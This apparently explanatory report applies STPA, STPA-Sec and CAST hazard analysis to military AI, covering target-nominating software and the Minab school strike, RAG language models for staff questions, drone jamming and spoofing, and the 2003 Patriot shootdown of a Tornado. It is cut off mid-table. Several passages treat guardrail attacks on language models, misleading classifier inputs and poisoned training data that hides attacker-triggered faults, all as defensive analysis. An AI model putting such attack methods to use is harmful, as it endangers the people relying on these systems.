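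Military risk assessment has a similar gap. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, explains that operational commanders weigh "risk to mission" and "risk to force" before they deploy a system. Risk to force covers the safety of US personnel and of allied and partner forces. Shanahan adds that the Department of Defense also tries to minimise civilian casualties and that lawyers review every weapon. But if an analyst copied only the two headings into Step 1, the analysis of a bombed clinic could count the wasted missile as a loss but not the harm to civilians.

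The following list is an illustration and does not come from a published analysis.

| Loss | What the analyst would miss without it |
|---|---|
| L1. Friendly personnel die or suffer injury. | A strike on a position that a friendly patrol has just occupied |
| L2. The mission fails. | An officer who distrusts the software and lets a launcher escape |
| L3. Civilians die or suffer injury, or civilian property suffers damage. | A strike on a barracks that has become a clinic |
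| L4. The conflict escalates beyond what political leaders intend. | A strike on a military radar that belongs to a country outside the war |
| L5. The force carries out an unlawful attack. | A strike that nobody verified on a school that happened to be empty |

L3 and L5 overlap, but neither can replace the other. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians, so an attack can cause L3 without causing L5. The law also generally judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a commander who relied in good faith on a wrong record may have acted lawfully even if the attack killed civilians. An analyst who listed only unlawful harm could leave out that case, although STPA is good at tracing wrong information.

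STPA does not determine how to trade one loss against another. Waiting for better information may protect civilians but give a launcher time to fire on friendly troops. The analysis can show that the delay affects both L1 and L3, but commanders and their governments have to decide how much risk of each loss to accept.

### Humanitarian law as constraints

Three rules of international humanitarian law translate fairly directly into safety constraints. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm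 would be excessive.

| Rule | Safety constraint on the commander | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Do not order a strike unless current evidence shows that the target is a military objective. | What the site is now, the date of each piece of evidence, and any evidence against the label |
| Proportionality | Do not order a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected advantage. | Who is likely to be there at the time of the strike, the weapon's effects, and the target's military value |
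| Precaution | Use every feasible check before the strike, and cancel it if the facts change. | New observations up to the last moment at which the crew can abort |

The translation is useful mainly because its last column turns a legal duty into a question about the design. If the screen shows a target's category but not the age of the evidence, even a conscientious commander cannot meet the first constraint.

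Engineers can make the distinction constraint testable by adding a numerical limit, such as requiring the newest image to be less than 30 days old. The law does not set that limit, and a site can change in a day, so meeting the limit would not prove that a strike was lawful. Proportionality is harder to test because no formula defines "excessive". Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that designers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. An analyst can still constrain the process by requiring that a named officer make the judgement, and only once there is an estimate of the civilians present.

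Article 36, a treaty rule, requires states to review new weapons for compliance with the law. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle pass such a review. They think the problem is how forces use the systems, since a large volume of targets changes the speed and scale of the work. They also note that Maven began as a video analysis tool and operators later adapted it to targeting. In STAMP terms, the software moved to a new place in the control structure, where its errors affect different decisions, so an analysis of the video tool would no longer apply.

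### An illustration: one order to strike

Consider an invented system in which information reaches the commander as follows:

1. A drone or satellite photographs a site.
2. A trained model combines the image with a record from a target database, then nominates the site as a target and gives a confidence score.
3. An analyst checks the nomination and forwards or rejects it.
4. The commander orders a strike, declines to, or asks for more information.
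5. The weapon crew launches and can abort until shortly before impact.

Commands also run the other way. The commander can tell the analyst to look again, and the analyst can ask for a new photograph. Another agency maintains the database, and neither the analyst nor the commander can correct it directly.

The hazards are:

- H1. A weapon is on its way to something that is not a military objective (L3, L5).
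- H2. A weapon is on its way to a military objective where the civilian harm would be excessive (L3, L5).
- H3. A weapon is on its way to a place where friendly forces are (L1).
- H4. An enemy who threatens the force or the mission remains free to act (L1, L2).
- H5. A weapon is on its way to a target that political leaders have ruled out (L4).

The control action to examine is the commander's order to strike.

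| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | The commander orders a strike on a former barracks that is now a clinic. | H1 |
| Provided | The commander orders a strike on a depot while a crowd is sheltering beside it. | H2 |
| Provided | The commander orders a strike on a radar across a neutral border. | H5 |
| Not provided | The commander does not order a strike on a launcher that is about to fire at friendly troops. | H4 |
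| Too early | The commander orders the strike before a friendly patrol has left the area. | H3 |
| Too late | The commander orders the strike after the launcher has driven away and a bus has stopped in its place. | H1, H4 |
| Lasts too long | The commander leaves the order in force after a new image shows civilians at the depot. | H2 |
| Stops too soon | The commander withdraws the order when one of two launchers is still able to fire. | H4 |

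The model does not appear in this table, but the loss scenarios describe its role. Two scenarios for the strike on the clinic follow.

In the first, the database still lists the site as a barracks, but the army has moved out. The model takes the category "barracks" from the record, finds long buildings inside a wall in the image, and reports 94% confidence. That score measures how well the image fits the label, not whether the label is still true. The analyst sees that the record and the model's nomination agree and takes this as confirmation, although the model got the category from the record.

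Suppose 5 of every 100 target records are out of date. An independent check that catches 4 of the 5 and passes all the valid records leaves 1 wrong target among 96, or about 1%. A model that copies the category from the record catches none, so the error rate stays at 5%, even though the screen shows two entries that agree. This leads to three constraints. The interface must show the date and origin of every item, the model must not use a record as evidence that the same record is correct, and any unresolved note about a site must block its nomination.

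The second scenario involves time pressure. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so two analysts can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift. The model nominates 120 targets, which leaves eight minutes for each if the analysts divide their time evenly. They save time by no longer asking for new photographs, but still mark every target "reviewed". The commander assumes the word means what it did last month, and so believes that somebody has looked at a recent picture of the clinic.

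The constraint here is on the flow of work, so the commander may receive no more nominations than the analysts can fully check, and the mark must state which checks they carried out. The other 72 targets must then wait. Some may be launchers, so the command must decide before the campaign which kinds of target can go first. Extra time would help little in the stale-record scenario if the analyst spent it rereading the same record.

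### The strike on the school in Minab

Both scenarios resemble what officials have told reporters about a real attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early death counts were 168 or higher. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

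The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. US intelligence continued to list the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

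Central Command, which ran the operation, relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which draws on the Washington Post, also reports Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, the staff thought the software was doing a check that Palantir had never promised. This is the kind of gap in authority that analysts use STPA-Teaming to find. A separate step to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target was optional, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out.

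Much of the public argument has been about whether humans or AI caused the strike. Former officials blamed humans, because people had curated the stale data. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which follows Bloomberg's account of the investigation, finds nothing to establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school, but it lists heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among the failures. These findings are compatible in STAMP, because a person can make the final decision using a process model that a database, software and a hurried schedule all helped make inaccurate.

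Speed probably mattered, but the published figures do not show how much. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how much time was spent on the school, because planners may have prepared many of the targets in advance and separate teams could have worked in parallel.

These details come from officials who spoke to reporters, often at second hand, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More AI will help if it draws on evidence that did not come from the old record, such as the Minab school's own website. The Decoder mentions one proposal of this kind, an automatic comparison with public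 services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review.

Other armed forces use similar software. Assaad and Dorsey cite reports that Israeli systems designed to produce large numbers of targets in Gaza contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the systems had limited accuracy. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports that Ukraine's defence minister has confirmed that targeting models within Delta, the country's command system, are being trained on battlefield data.

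### Language models that answer staff questions

Published STPA work on military language models deals with a more routine task, answering questions about planning orders. Commanders and their staffs issue these orders, which can run to more than 100 pages, so a system that answers questions about them could save time. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses such a system for the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

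The system uses an embedding model to turn the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval agent finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and a large language model writes an answer from those passages. In Schulker's analysis, the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. The constraints include curating the data, running automated tests and setting an interval for retraining.

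Schulker lists 17 UCAs. Three concern the embedding model, four the retrieval agent and four the language model. The other six concern access, the interfaces and the user, and one of them is that the human does not oversee the system's outputs. A wrong answer can therefore start outside the language model. Suppose an officer asks which bridges the force must not attack. The retrieval agent finds the right paragraph of the original order but misses an amendment that added another bridge. The language model summarises the paragraph accurately, but the officer gets an incomplete list.

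Schulker also compared the 17 UCAs with existing measures of language models. Some classes of measure were unrelated to the losses, and the literature in January 2024 was no help in measuring cyber and information security risks. STPA can therefore help a team with limited time drop tests that do not relate to any loss and see which tests it still has to invent.

The definition of the loss as a planning decision based on faulty information is less useful. Such a decision may not lead to harm, since an officer may correct it or the error may not matter. The definition also treats an error about the number of field kitchens the same as an error about protected bridges. Extending the analysis to losses L1 to L5 would separate these errors and show which answers need a second source.

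Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, take a similar design further towards testing. They work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and wrote for the Defense Department office that oversees developmental testing. Their case is a fictional intelligence system, and their example user is a business analyst who studies competitors. Experts had found it hard to list hazards from scratch, and long lists overwhelmed programme managers. MITRE therefore combined STPA with the research literature on generative AI and reduced the results to six scenarios, each with ratings for the example.

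| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on mission | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains malicious content. | High | Moderate | Attacks by testers on the guardrails and the system; benchmarks |
| A user employs the system for an unauthorised purpose. | Low | Moderate | Attacks by testers |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content. | Low | Low | Attacks by testers; benchmarks |
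| Poor output goes undetected. | High | High | User tests; measures of answers and retrieval; benchmarks |
| The user cannot correct poor output. | Low | High | User tests of corrections and fallbacks |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little. | Moderate | Moderate | User tests with assessments of trust |

Only undetected poor output is rated high on both scales, and it is also the scenario that most resembles the stale target record. Several of the proposed measures apply to it. Context precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and context recall is the share of relevant passages that the system retrieves. If five passages are relevant to a question and the system retrieves four passages, three of which are relevant, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. Faithfulness measures whether the answer follows from the retrieved passages, while answer correctness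 compares it with an expert's answer.

The difference between the last two measures matters greatly for targeting. If a site is no longer a naval barracks, a system that retrieves a ten-year-old record and reports "naval barracks" is faithful to its source but wrong. Testers would notice the error only if their expert knew what the site is now. If the expert took the reference answer from the same database, the system would score perfectly on both measures.

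The scheme also shows where testers can measure over-reliance. MITRE divides testing into four levels: the model, the component, the capability (the assembled software) and the system, which includes the people. Reliance appears only at the system level, so a language model's benchmark score cannot establish whether a tired intelligence officer will notice its mistakes. Charnetzki and Pomales give no test results, so the six scenarios are a plan for testing this.

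Harguess (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, applies a security version of STPA to a decision-support system with both generative and predictive parts. The unsafe control actions include outputs that bypass validation and feedback that arrives late when time is short. Harguess calls the system "representative", Schulker's was a proposed use, and MITRE's was fictional, so none of the three analyses covers a targeting system in service. No STPA or CAST of one appears to be public, though armed forces or contractors may have carried out such analyses in secret. For Minab, a CAST would need to establish what each person could see, what each believed Maven had checked, and why that belief seemed reasonable at the time. The published accounts answer these questions only in part.

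### Whether human approval works as a control

Many governments and armed forces respond to such risks by requiring a person to approve each strike. One argument for this concerns responsibility. Assaad and Dorsey argue that commanders have legal duties they cannot delegate to a machine, and that people must keep the authority to question or override its recommendations, especially when time is short. Shanahan likewise holds that humans remain accountable whatever tools they use. Another argument is that a person can bring in knowledge the software lacks. At Minab, an officer with a few minutes to search online might have found the school's website.

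Critics doubt that a person at the end of a fast process can reliably judge whether to approve an attack. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* reviews the debate using human-factors research. Time pressure, fatigue and too much information all weaken an operator's judgement. Better automation can make the problem worse, because people who rarely have to step in become less able to do so. Patriot missile crews, in an earlier case, relied heavily on a machine's classifications. For these reasons, Schraagen places most human control earlier, with the many people who choose targets, set limits and test the system, sometimes over months. For targets that appear suddenly, Mary Cummings, a researcher Schraagen cites, would go further and certify a weapon through rigorous tests showing that it performs better than humans would.

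Schraagen's chapter also includes an objection from the philosopher Linda Eggert that control before a weapon's activation does not prove that nobody needs control afterwards. Minab supports her objection. People had set up the database and the targeting process long before the war, but someone still needed to check the site one last time because it had changed. Minab also supports Schraagen, because the analyst's tool was not linked to the database, a fault that no officer could have repaired on the day.

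Human approval can become less effective as a model improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 wrong strikes go ahead. The model is then improved until only 2 nominations in 100 are wrong. Because reviewers now see so few errors, they catch only 30% of them, and 1.4 wrong strikes go ahead. The model's errors have fallen by 80%, but wrong strikes have fallen by only 30%. If the command also processes 1,000 targets instead of 100 because the model is better, wrong strikes rise from 2 to 14.

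The result depends on the catch rate, which a command can measure by inserting nominations known to be wrong into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. It should also insert some that are correct but surprising, because an officer who rejects everything unusual will reject real threats too. The test would have to match the wartime workload, since a catch rate measured when officers are less busy would not apply at the start of a war.

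Analysts can use STAMP to judge an approval step before running that test. The approving officer is a controller, and so must know which constraint to enforce, be able to refuse without stopping the whole operation, have evidence that does not come from the software under review, and understand what the software has and has not checked. Without independent evidence, the officer can catch a typing error or an obviously absurd target, but not a stale record that looks normal.

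This also affects how much testing advisory software should get. Shanahan's framework puts software that helps to plan attacks in a category below weapons and suggests that commanders might tolerate more risk from it. That is reasonable if the officer receiving the advice can detect its errors. If the officer can't, the software effectively selects the targets, and there is no reason to test it less strictly than a weapon.

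## Enemies who jam, deceive and break in

The Have Leash team assumed that no enemy would interfere with its test flight. In war, an enemy studies a system to learn how to make it fail. The enemy may jam a radio link, send false signals to a sensor or break into a computer. Sometimes the enemy only has to wait for conditions in which the system already performs badly.

Enemies undermine the use of probabilities to decide which dangers matter. *An STPA Primer* (2013) explains that analysts can reasonably assign probabilities to failures in techniques such as fault tree analysis because these techniques treat failures as random. Suppose a drone guarding a base fails to detect vehicles only when the sun is low and the air is dusty, which happens for one hour in 10,000. An engineer might accept that risk, but an enemy can attack during that hour.

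When chance selects the conditions, the expected loss is an average weighted by probability:

expected loss = Σ P(c) × L(c)

Here c is a condition, P(c) is its probability and L(c) is the loss it leads to. An enemy who can create or wait for any condition in a set A will choose the worst one:

loss = max L(c), for c in A

The probability no longer appears, so the outcome depends on which conditions belong to A, and that depends on what the enemy knows and can do. STPA suits this problem better than a fault tree does, because its analysts already look for hazards under worst-case conditions and do not discard a scenario for being improbable.

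### The security version of STPA

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, introduced STPA-Sec, which extends the method to deliberate interference. They want analysts to pay less attention to the threat that immediately causes a loss and more to the system structure that allowed the threat to succeed. Analysts still draw a control structure and look for the same four types of unsafe control action. The main changes come in the first and last steps:

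- In Step 1, the losses extend to anything the mission has to protect, including secrets and the success of the mission itself. Analysts list vulnerabilities, which are states that an attacker could exploit, in the place of hazards.
- In Step 4, analysts ask whether somebody could bring about each cause on purpose. Commands and feedback may be missing, late or wrong because of a fault, or because an enemy has blocked, delayed or changed them.

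A fighter pilot may mistake a friendly helicopter for a hostile one because a radio signal was lost or because an enemy sent a false signal. In both cases, the pilot has the same wrong mental model and makes the same wrong decision to fire. A team that has finished a safety analysis can therefore reuse much of it in a security analysis.

Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, applied STPA-Sec to a small military reconnaissance drone. They began with a discussion among two commanders, two system designers and an analyst. It produced three losses, in order of priority:

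1. The force loses people or equipment because information is missing or wrong.
2. The force loses classified technology or knowledge.
3. Valuable equipment, personnel or civilians come to harm because nobody controls the drone.

The discussion also showed which functions the mission most needed. If the drone lost its satellite position, an inertial system would calculate the position from the drone's movements, and the mission might still succeed. Without video, the mission would fail, and commanders might have to send soldiers to look instead. Carter and colleagues therefore give top priority to the integrity of the video.

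Their published tables barely address the enemy, however. They cover four control actions by the mission planner, such as designating the area to watch, and the constraints require the planner to define the area clearly and name a specific target. Those constraints would be the same if nobody were trying to interfere. Methods of protecting the video are outside the paper's scope. *A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020) takes the analysis of another small drone as far as setting criteria for its architecture. Two US Air Force Academy cadets did that work over a semester, with advice from drone operators.

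### Starting from a list of threats

In *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) argue that security engineers should start with vulnerabilities, because removing one may stop several threats, including some that nobody has thought of. Engineers have more often started by listing attackers and attacks, then added a defence against each.

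No one can protect every part of a system, and deciding what to protect requires some idea of who might attack. Carter and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that a small hand-launched drone in Iraq probably faces far fewer threats than a large strategic drone used against another state. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017), a companion study of the small drone, adds that an adversary would have little time to notice such a mission or plan a persistent attack on it.

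*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied three methods to the same ship system. STPA-Sec was good at finding hazards from the ship's control actions and structure, while STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, organised the search for attacks. The study found that the methods could improve one another. None of them covered how easy a part is to attack or how skilled the attacker would have to be, which an analyst needs to know to decide what belongs in set A.

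Yu and colleagues also report that other researchers found STPA-Sec gives little guidance on intentional scenarios and can miss breaches of confidentiality. For example, an enemy could get secret information by watching a reconnaissance drone's video, even if the drone carried out every command correctly and no control action was unsafe. Yu and colleagues replace the control structure with a diagram of data flows. In a system that unlocks a car with a phone, they found more information-related problems this way than with STPA-Sec. They were evaluating their own method, but STPA-Sec does have the gap they were trying to fill.

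### One control loop under attack

An enemy could interfere at several points with an uncrewed aircraft that watches a road. An operator sends the aircraft commands by radio and receives its reports. The autopilot gets its position from satellite signals, and a trained classifier labels the vehicles in the camera images.

| Interference | Effect on the control loop | Constraint or extra feedback |
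|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the radio link | Commands and reports stop arriving. | The aircraft must detect the loss within a set time and switch to behaviour that the commander approved before take-off. |
| False position signals | The autopilot's process model contains the wrong position. | The autopilot must compare the satellite position with an independent estimate and reject it if they differ too much. |
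| Misleading inputs to the classifier | A wrong label enters the operator's or autopilot's process model. | Neither may take a dangerous action on the label until a different kind of sensor confirms it. |
| Altered training data | The classifier has a fault before take-off. | Developers must record where the data came from, control who can change them, and test the classifier on separately collected data. |

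Jamming is usually easier to handle than deception, because the aircraft can detect that a signal has stopped. A false position looks like a normal one and defeats any geofence filter that relies on it.

An independent estimate only limits the harm. Suppose the inertial system's error can grow by 1 kilometre per hour of flight. After five hours its estimate may be 5 kilometres from the true position, so the autopilot must tolerate a difference of 5 kilometres to avoid rejecting genuine signals. It could then accept a false position 5 kilometres from the inertial estimate, which could itself be 5 kilometres from the true position, for a total error of up to 10 kilometres. The aircraft must therefore stay more than 10 kilometres from any border it must not cross, or have another way to check its position, such as matching the ground below to a map.

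The classifier needs a different safeguard. The Department of Defense warns that small changes to the inputs can deceive learned components, and that there may be no operator to notice an absurd result. Requiring several images to agree protects less against deception than against random errors. If each image independently had a 10% chance of error, the probability of getting five in a row wrong would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But an object that misleads the classifier in one image may mislead it in all five. A radar or heat sensor offers better protection because a disguise that works on a camera may not work on these sensors.

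Researchers have seldom studied how such errors spread through a whole system. According to *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), research on fooling models and research on system failures have developed largely separately. A classifier's error rate under attack does not show whether those errors would make the aircraft do anything dangerous. The control structure helps an analyst find out, because it shows which controllers use the label and what other information they receive.

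Training data can be faulty without an enemy, but an enemy who alters them may produce a fault that appears only in circumstances that suit the enemy, and ordinary tests may never include those circumstances. An enemy may also mislead the classifier without breaking in. The Department of Defense notes that adversary nations hide their capabilities and mislead US observers about their tactics, so the classifier may learn the wrong thing even from data that nobody has tampered with. Engineers should therefore place at least one safeguard outside the trained component.

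### Ukrainian drones in Baltic airspace

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian ports came down in all three Baltic states within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts named Russian jamming and false satellite signals as a likely cause. Small navigational errors can also grow over long flights, and some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

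The incursions continued for months. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace one night in November. By early December, Estonia's defence minister had counted 39 entries on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

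The governments disagree about the cause. Ukrainian officials say that Russia deliberately redirects the drones, and Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson saying so. Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. The Estonian minister lists mistakes in setting the routes among the possible causes.

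Counting stray drones cannot settle the question. *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*, published by Forsal, reports, citing the Finnish armed forces, that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week in late March. If only 1% had gone off course by accident, about 25 would have strayed that week.

An analyst could write the same safety constraint whatever makes the drones stray: a drone must not fly near a third country's border when its position is uncertain. The remedy still depends on the cause. Estonia advised Ukraine to use other attack corridors. A route farther from the border should help if the drones stray as a side effect of the jamming that protects the ports, but if Russia is steering them on purpose, it can respond to the new route.

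In May, one of the drones crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, setting off a political crisis in which the prime minister announced her resignation. A NATO fighter shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. An analysis that listed only a failed strike and harm to bystanders as losses would have missed the damage to Ukraine's relations with its allies.

### Safety measures that help the enemy

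Designers often make a drone fly home when it loses its radio link. If the link failed by chance on one flight in 100, this rule would end that one mission early and might save an aircraft. But an enemy who can jam the area could send home every drone that enters it. The jammer then acts as another controller, and the analyst can draw it in the control structure with "return home" as its control action.

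Other responses to a lost link have their own disadvantages.

| Response | Benefit | Disadvantage when an enemy is jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | The drone leaves the area in a planned way. | The enemy can stop the mission at will. |
| Continue the mission | Jamming alone does not stop it. | Nobody can cancel the task if civilians appear. |
| Circle and wait | The operator may regain contact. | The drone uses up fuel within the enemy's reach. |
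| Land at once | The uncontrolled flight ends quickly. | The enemy may capture the drone. |

A designer can combine these responses to jamming. A surveillance drone could continue along its approved route for ten minutes and then fly home, while an armed one could be barred from releasing a weapon until contact returned. Flying home requires a reliable position, so a drone that does this also needs protection against false signals.

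Safety and security conflict more directly when a drone lands. One hazard in Carter and colleagues' analysis is losing control of the drone in an unacceptable area, and their worst case is that it comes down in enemy territory with minimal damage. The enemy would then have intact technology and perhaps classified information, although a safety engineer would normally welcome a gentle landing.

Erasing the drone's memory before it lands would protect the information without a violent crash. But erasing can itself be an unsafe control action. If the drone erased its memory by mistake over friendly territory, it would destroy the reconnaissance data it was sent to collect. That would violate the Have Leash constraint that the aircraft must store its data until someone can offload them. The analyst therefore has to specify where and when erasure is allowed, and what the drone should do if it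 does not know where it is.

Predictable behaviour creates another conflict between safety and security. Pilots need to know what a wingman will do when its link fails, but an enemy benefits from the same knowledge. Keeping the behaviour secret helps only until the enemy has watched a few drones turn back. If separate teams handle safety and security, each may write a requirement that defeats the other's. Using one control structure for both analyses makes such conflicts easier to find before anyone builds the aircraft.

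### Opponents who adapt

An enemy can respond to each new defence, so an analysis completed during design may soon be out of date. The literature review *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) warns against modelling threats once and assuming they will not change, because the resulting weaknesses become part of the design. Yu and colleagues argue that controlling vulnerabilities protects a system even against unknown threats.

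That answer works well for the early steps of STPA-Sec. When a new jammer appears, a drone must still stay out of a neighbouring country's airspace, and a command to fly there is still unsafe. But the jammer can change the loss scenarios and the constraints based on them. The castle comparison also fits learned components poorly. Engineers can encrypt an open radio link, but nobody can list every input that would mislead a neural network. Engineers can still limit what happens when an unknown input misleads it.

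The Department of Defense recommends repeated adversarial testing, in which testers simulate enemy action, and further attacks by "red teams" after the system enters service. It acknowledges that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Analysts can make these assumptions easier to check by recording each one beside the constraint that depends on it. The 10-kilometre border margin, for example, rests on the assumption that inertial error grows by no more than 1 kilometre an hour. If flight records show faster growth, the team knows which constraint to revise before a drone crosses the border.

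Frequent revision takes a lot of work. *SAMD* (2026) reports that none of the existing STPA tools it compared supports STPA-Sec. It presents a tool for medical devices that generates scenarios using language models and databases of known vulnerabilities. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) also draws on CAST analyses of similar devices, including older ones without learned components. Such tools could shorten the time between revisions. They may be less useful for weapons, because public databases record only disclosed attacks and weaknesses, and a military opponent has good reason to keep a new method secret until a war begins.

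## How CAST works, shown on the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

CAST uses the same ideas as STPA but starts from an accident that has happened. The analyst has recordings, wreckage and witnesses, but also knows the outcome, which can make the decisions of the people involved look more foolish than they were.

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and missiles. Its software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The software used classification rules written by engineers, with no machine learning. The case is still relevant to systems that use machine learning, because the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to act on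 the software's classification.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson, applies STAMP to the shootdown using CAST. It takes its facts about the accident from two public reports, one British and one American. The thesis demonstrates the method well but does not test it independently.

### The steps

Leveson's 2019 CAST handbook divides the analysis into five steps. The 2013 thesis follows the nine steps in *Engineering a Safer World*, which cover most of the same tasks.

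| Step | What the analyst does | Steps in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble the facts | Define the system, its hazards and its constraints, set out the events, and examine the physical equipment | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2. Model the control structure | Draw who controlled what, and with what feedback | 3 |
| 3. Analyse each controller | Find out what each one contributed to the loss and why | 6 |
| 4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole | Examine communication, coordination and changes over time | 7, 8 |
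| 5. Recommend changes | Propose changes that would enforce the constraints | 9 |

The versions differ more in what the analyst records about each controller. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, use the five-step form and record each controller's safety responsibilities, its role in the loss, and the answer to "Why?". McCarthy's tables list the constraints violated, the "failures and inadequate controls", the context and the flaws in the process model. An analyst can fill in the first two without explaining anything, and at some levels of command McCarthy does little more than that.

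The five-step form also ends with an improvement programme, whereas the thesis ends with a list of recommendations.

### Step 1: the facts

The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a short summary of the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. It puts the shootdown at 2348 on 22 March 2003, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. McCarthy uses the first date, while the Royal Air Force marked the twentieth anniversary on 23 March. The events were:

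1. Before engine start, the ground crew checked the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment and found it working. IFF equipment replies with a code when another station sends it a signal.
2. The Tornado flew its mission over Iraq as the second of a pair.
3. On returning to Kuwaiti airspace, the crew completed their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly.
4. The pilot began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base.
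5. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.
6. The battery sent the track an IFF signal and received no reply.
7. The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

McCarthy says that the Tornado was diving rapidly in a "combat landing" and that the battery was near Camp Doha, a US base in Kuwait. Neither detail is in the Ministry's summary. The Ministry says only that the pilot had just begun a descent and followed the published speeds and heights. The difference matters because a steep dive would make the software's mistake easier to excuse.

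McCarthy names three hazards: a friendly aircraft was within range of a missile system, nobody had identified it as friendly, and the system engaged it. As he acknowledges, nobody can remove the first without giving up the mission. The third is the accident already in progress. It would be more useful to define the hazard as the battery treating a friendly aircraft as hostile, because designers and commanders can act to prevent that.

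His safety constraints are easier to use:

- Friendly aircraft must be identifiable as friendly.
- Crews must not launch missiles at them.
- If a crew does launch one, there must be a way to stop the engagement.
- Air and ground forces must coordinate their activity.

McCarthy never returns to the third constraint. He does not establish whether the crew could have stopped the missile after launch, or whether they had any information that would have led them to try.

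The Tornado's IFF seems to be the only equipment that broke. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The coalition used two IFF modes in Iraq, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes.

The board and McCarthy both count the missing codes as a contributory factor, and McCarthy says that Mode 1 would have provided a double check. Whether it would have depends on how the Tornado's IFF failed. If a power supply shared by both modes failed, the aircraft could not have answered in either, and loading the codes would have made no difference in this case. There is no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF signal during the mission. The codes would still have protected other aircraft on which only Mode 4 had failed.

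### Step 2: the control structure

McCarthy's control structure covers the forces in the theatre of war.

| Controller | Location | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combined headquarters | Qatar | Overall command of the war |
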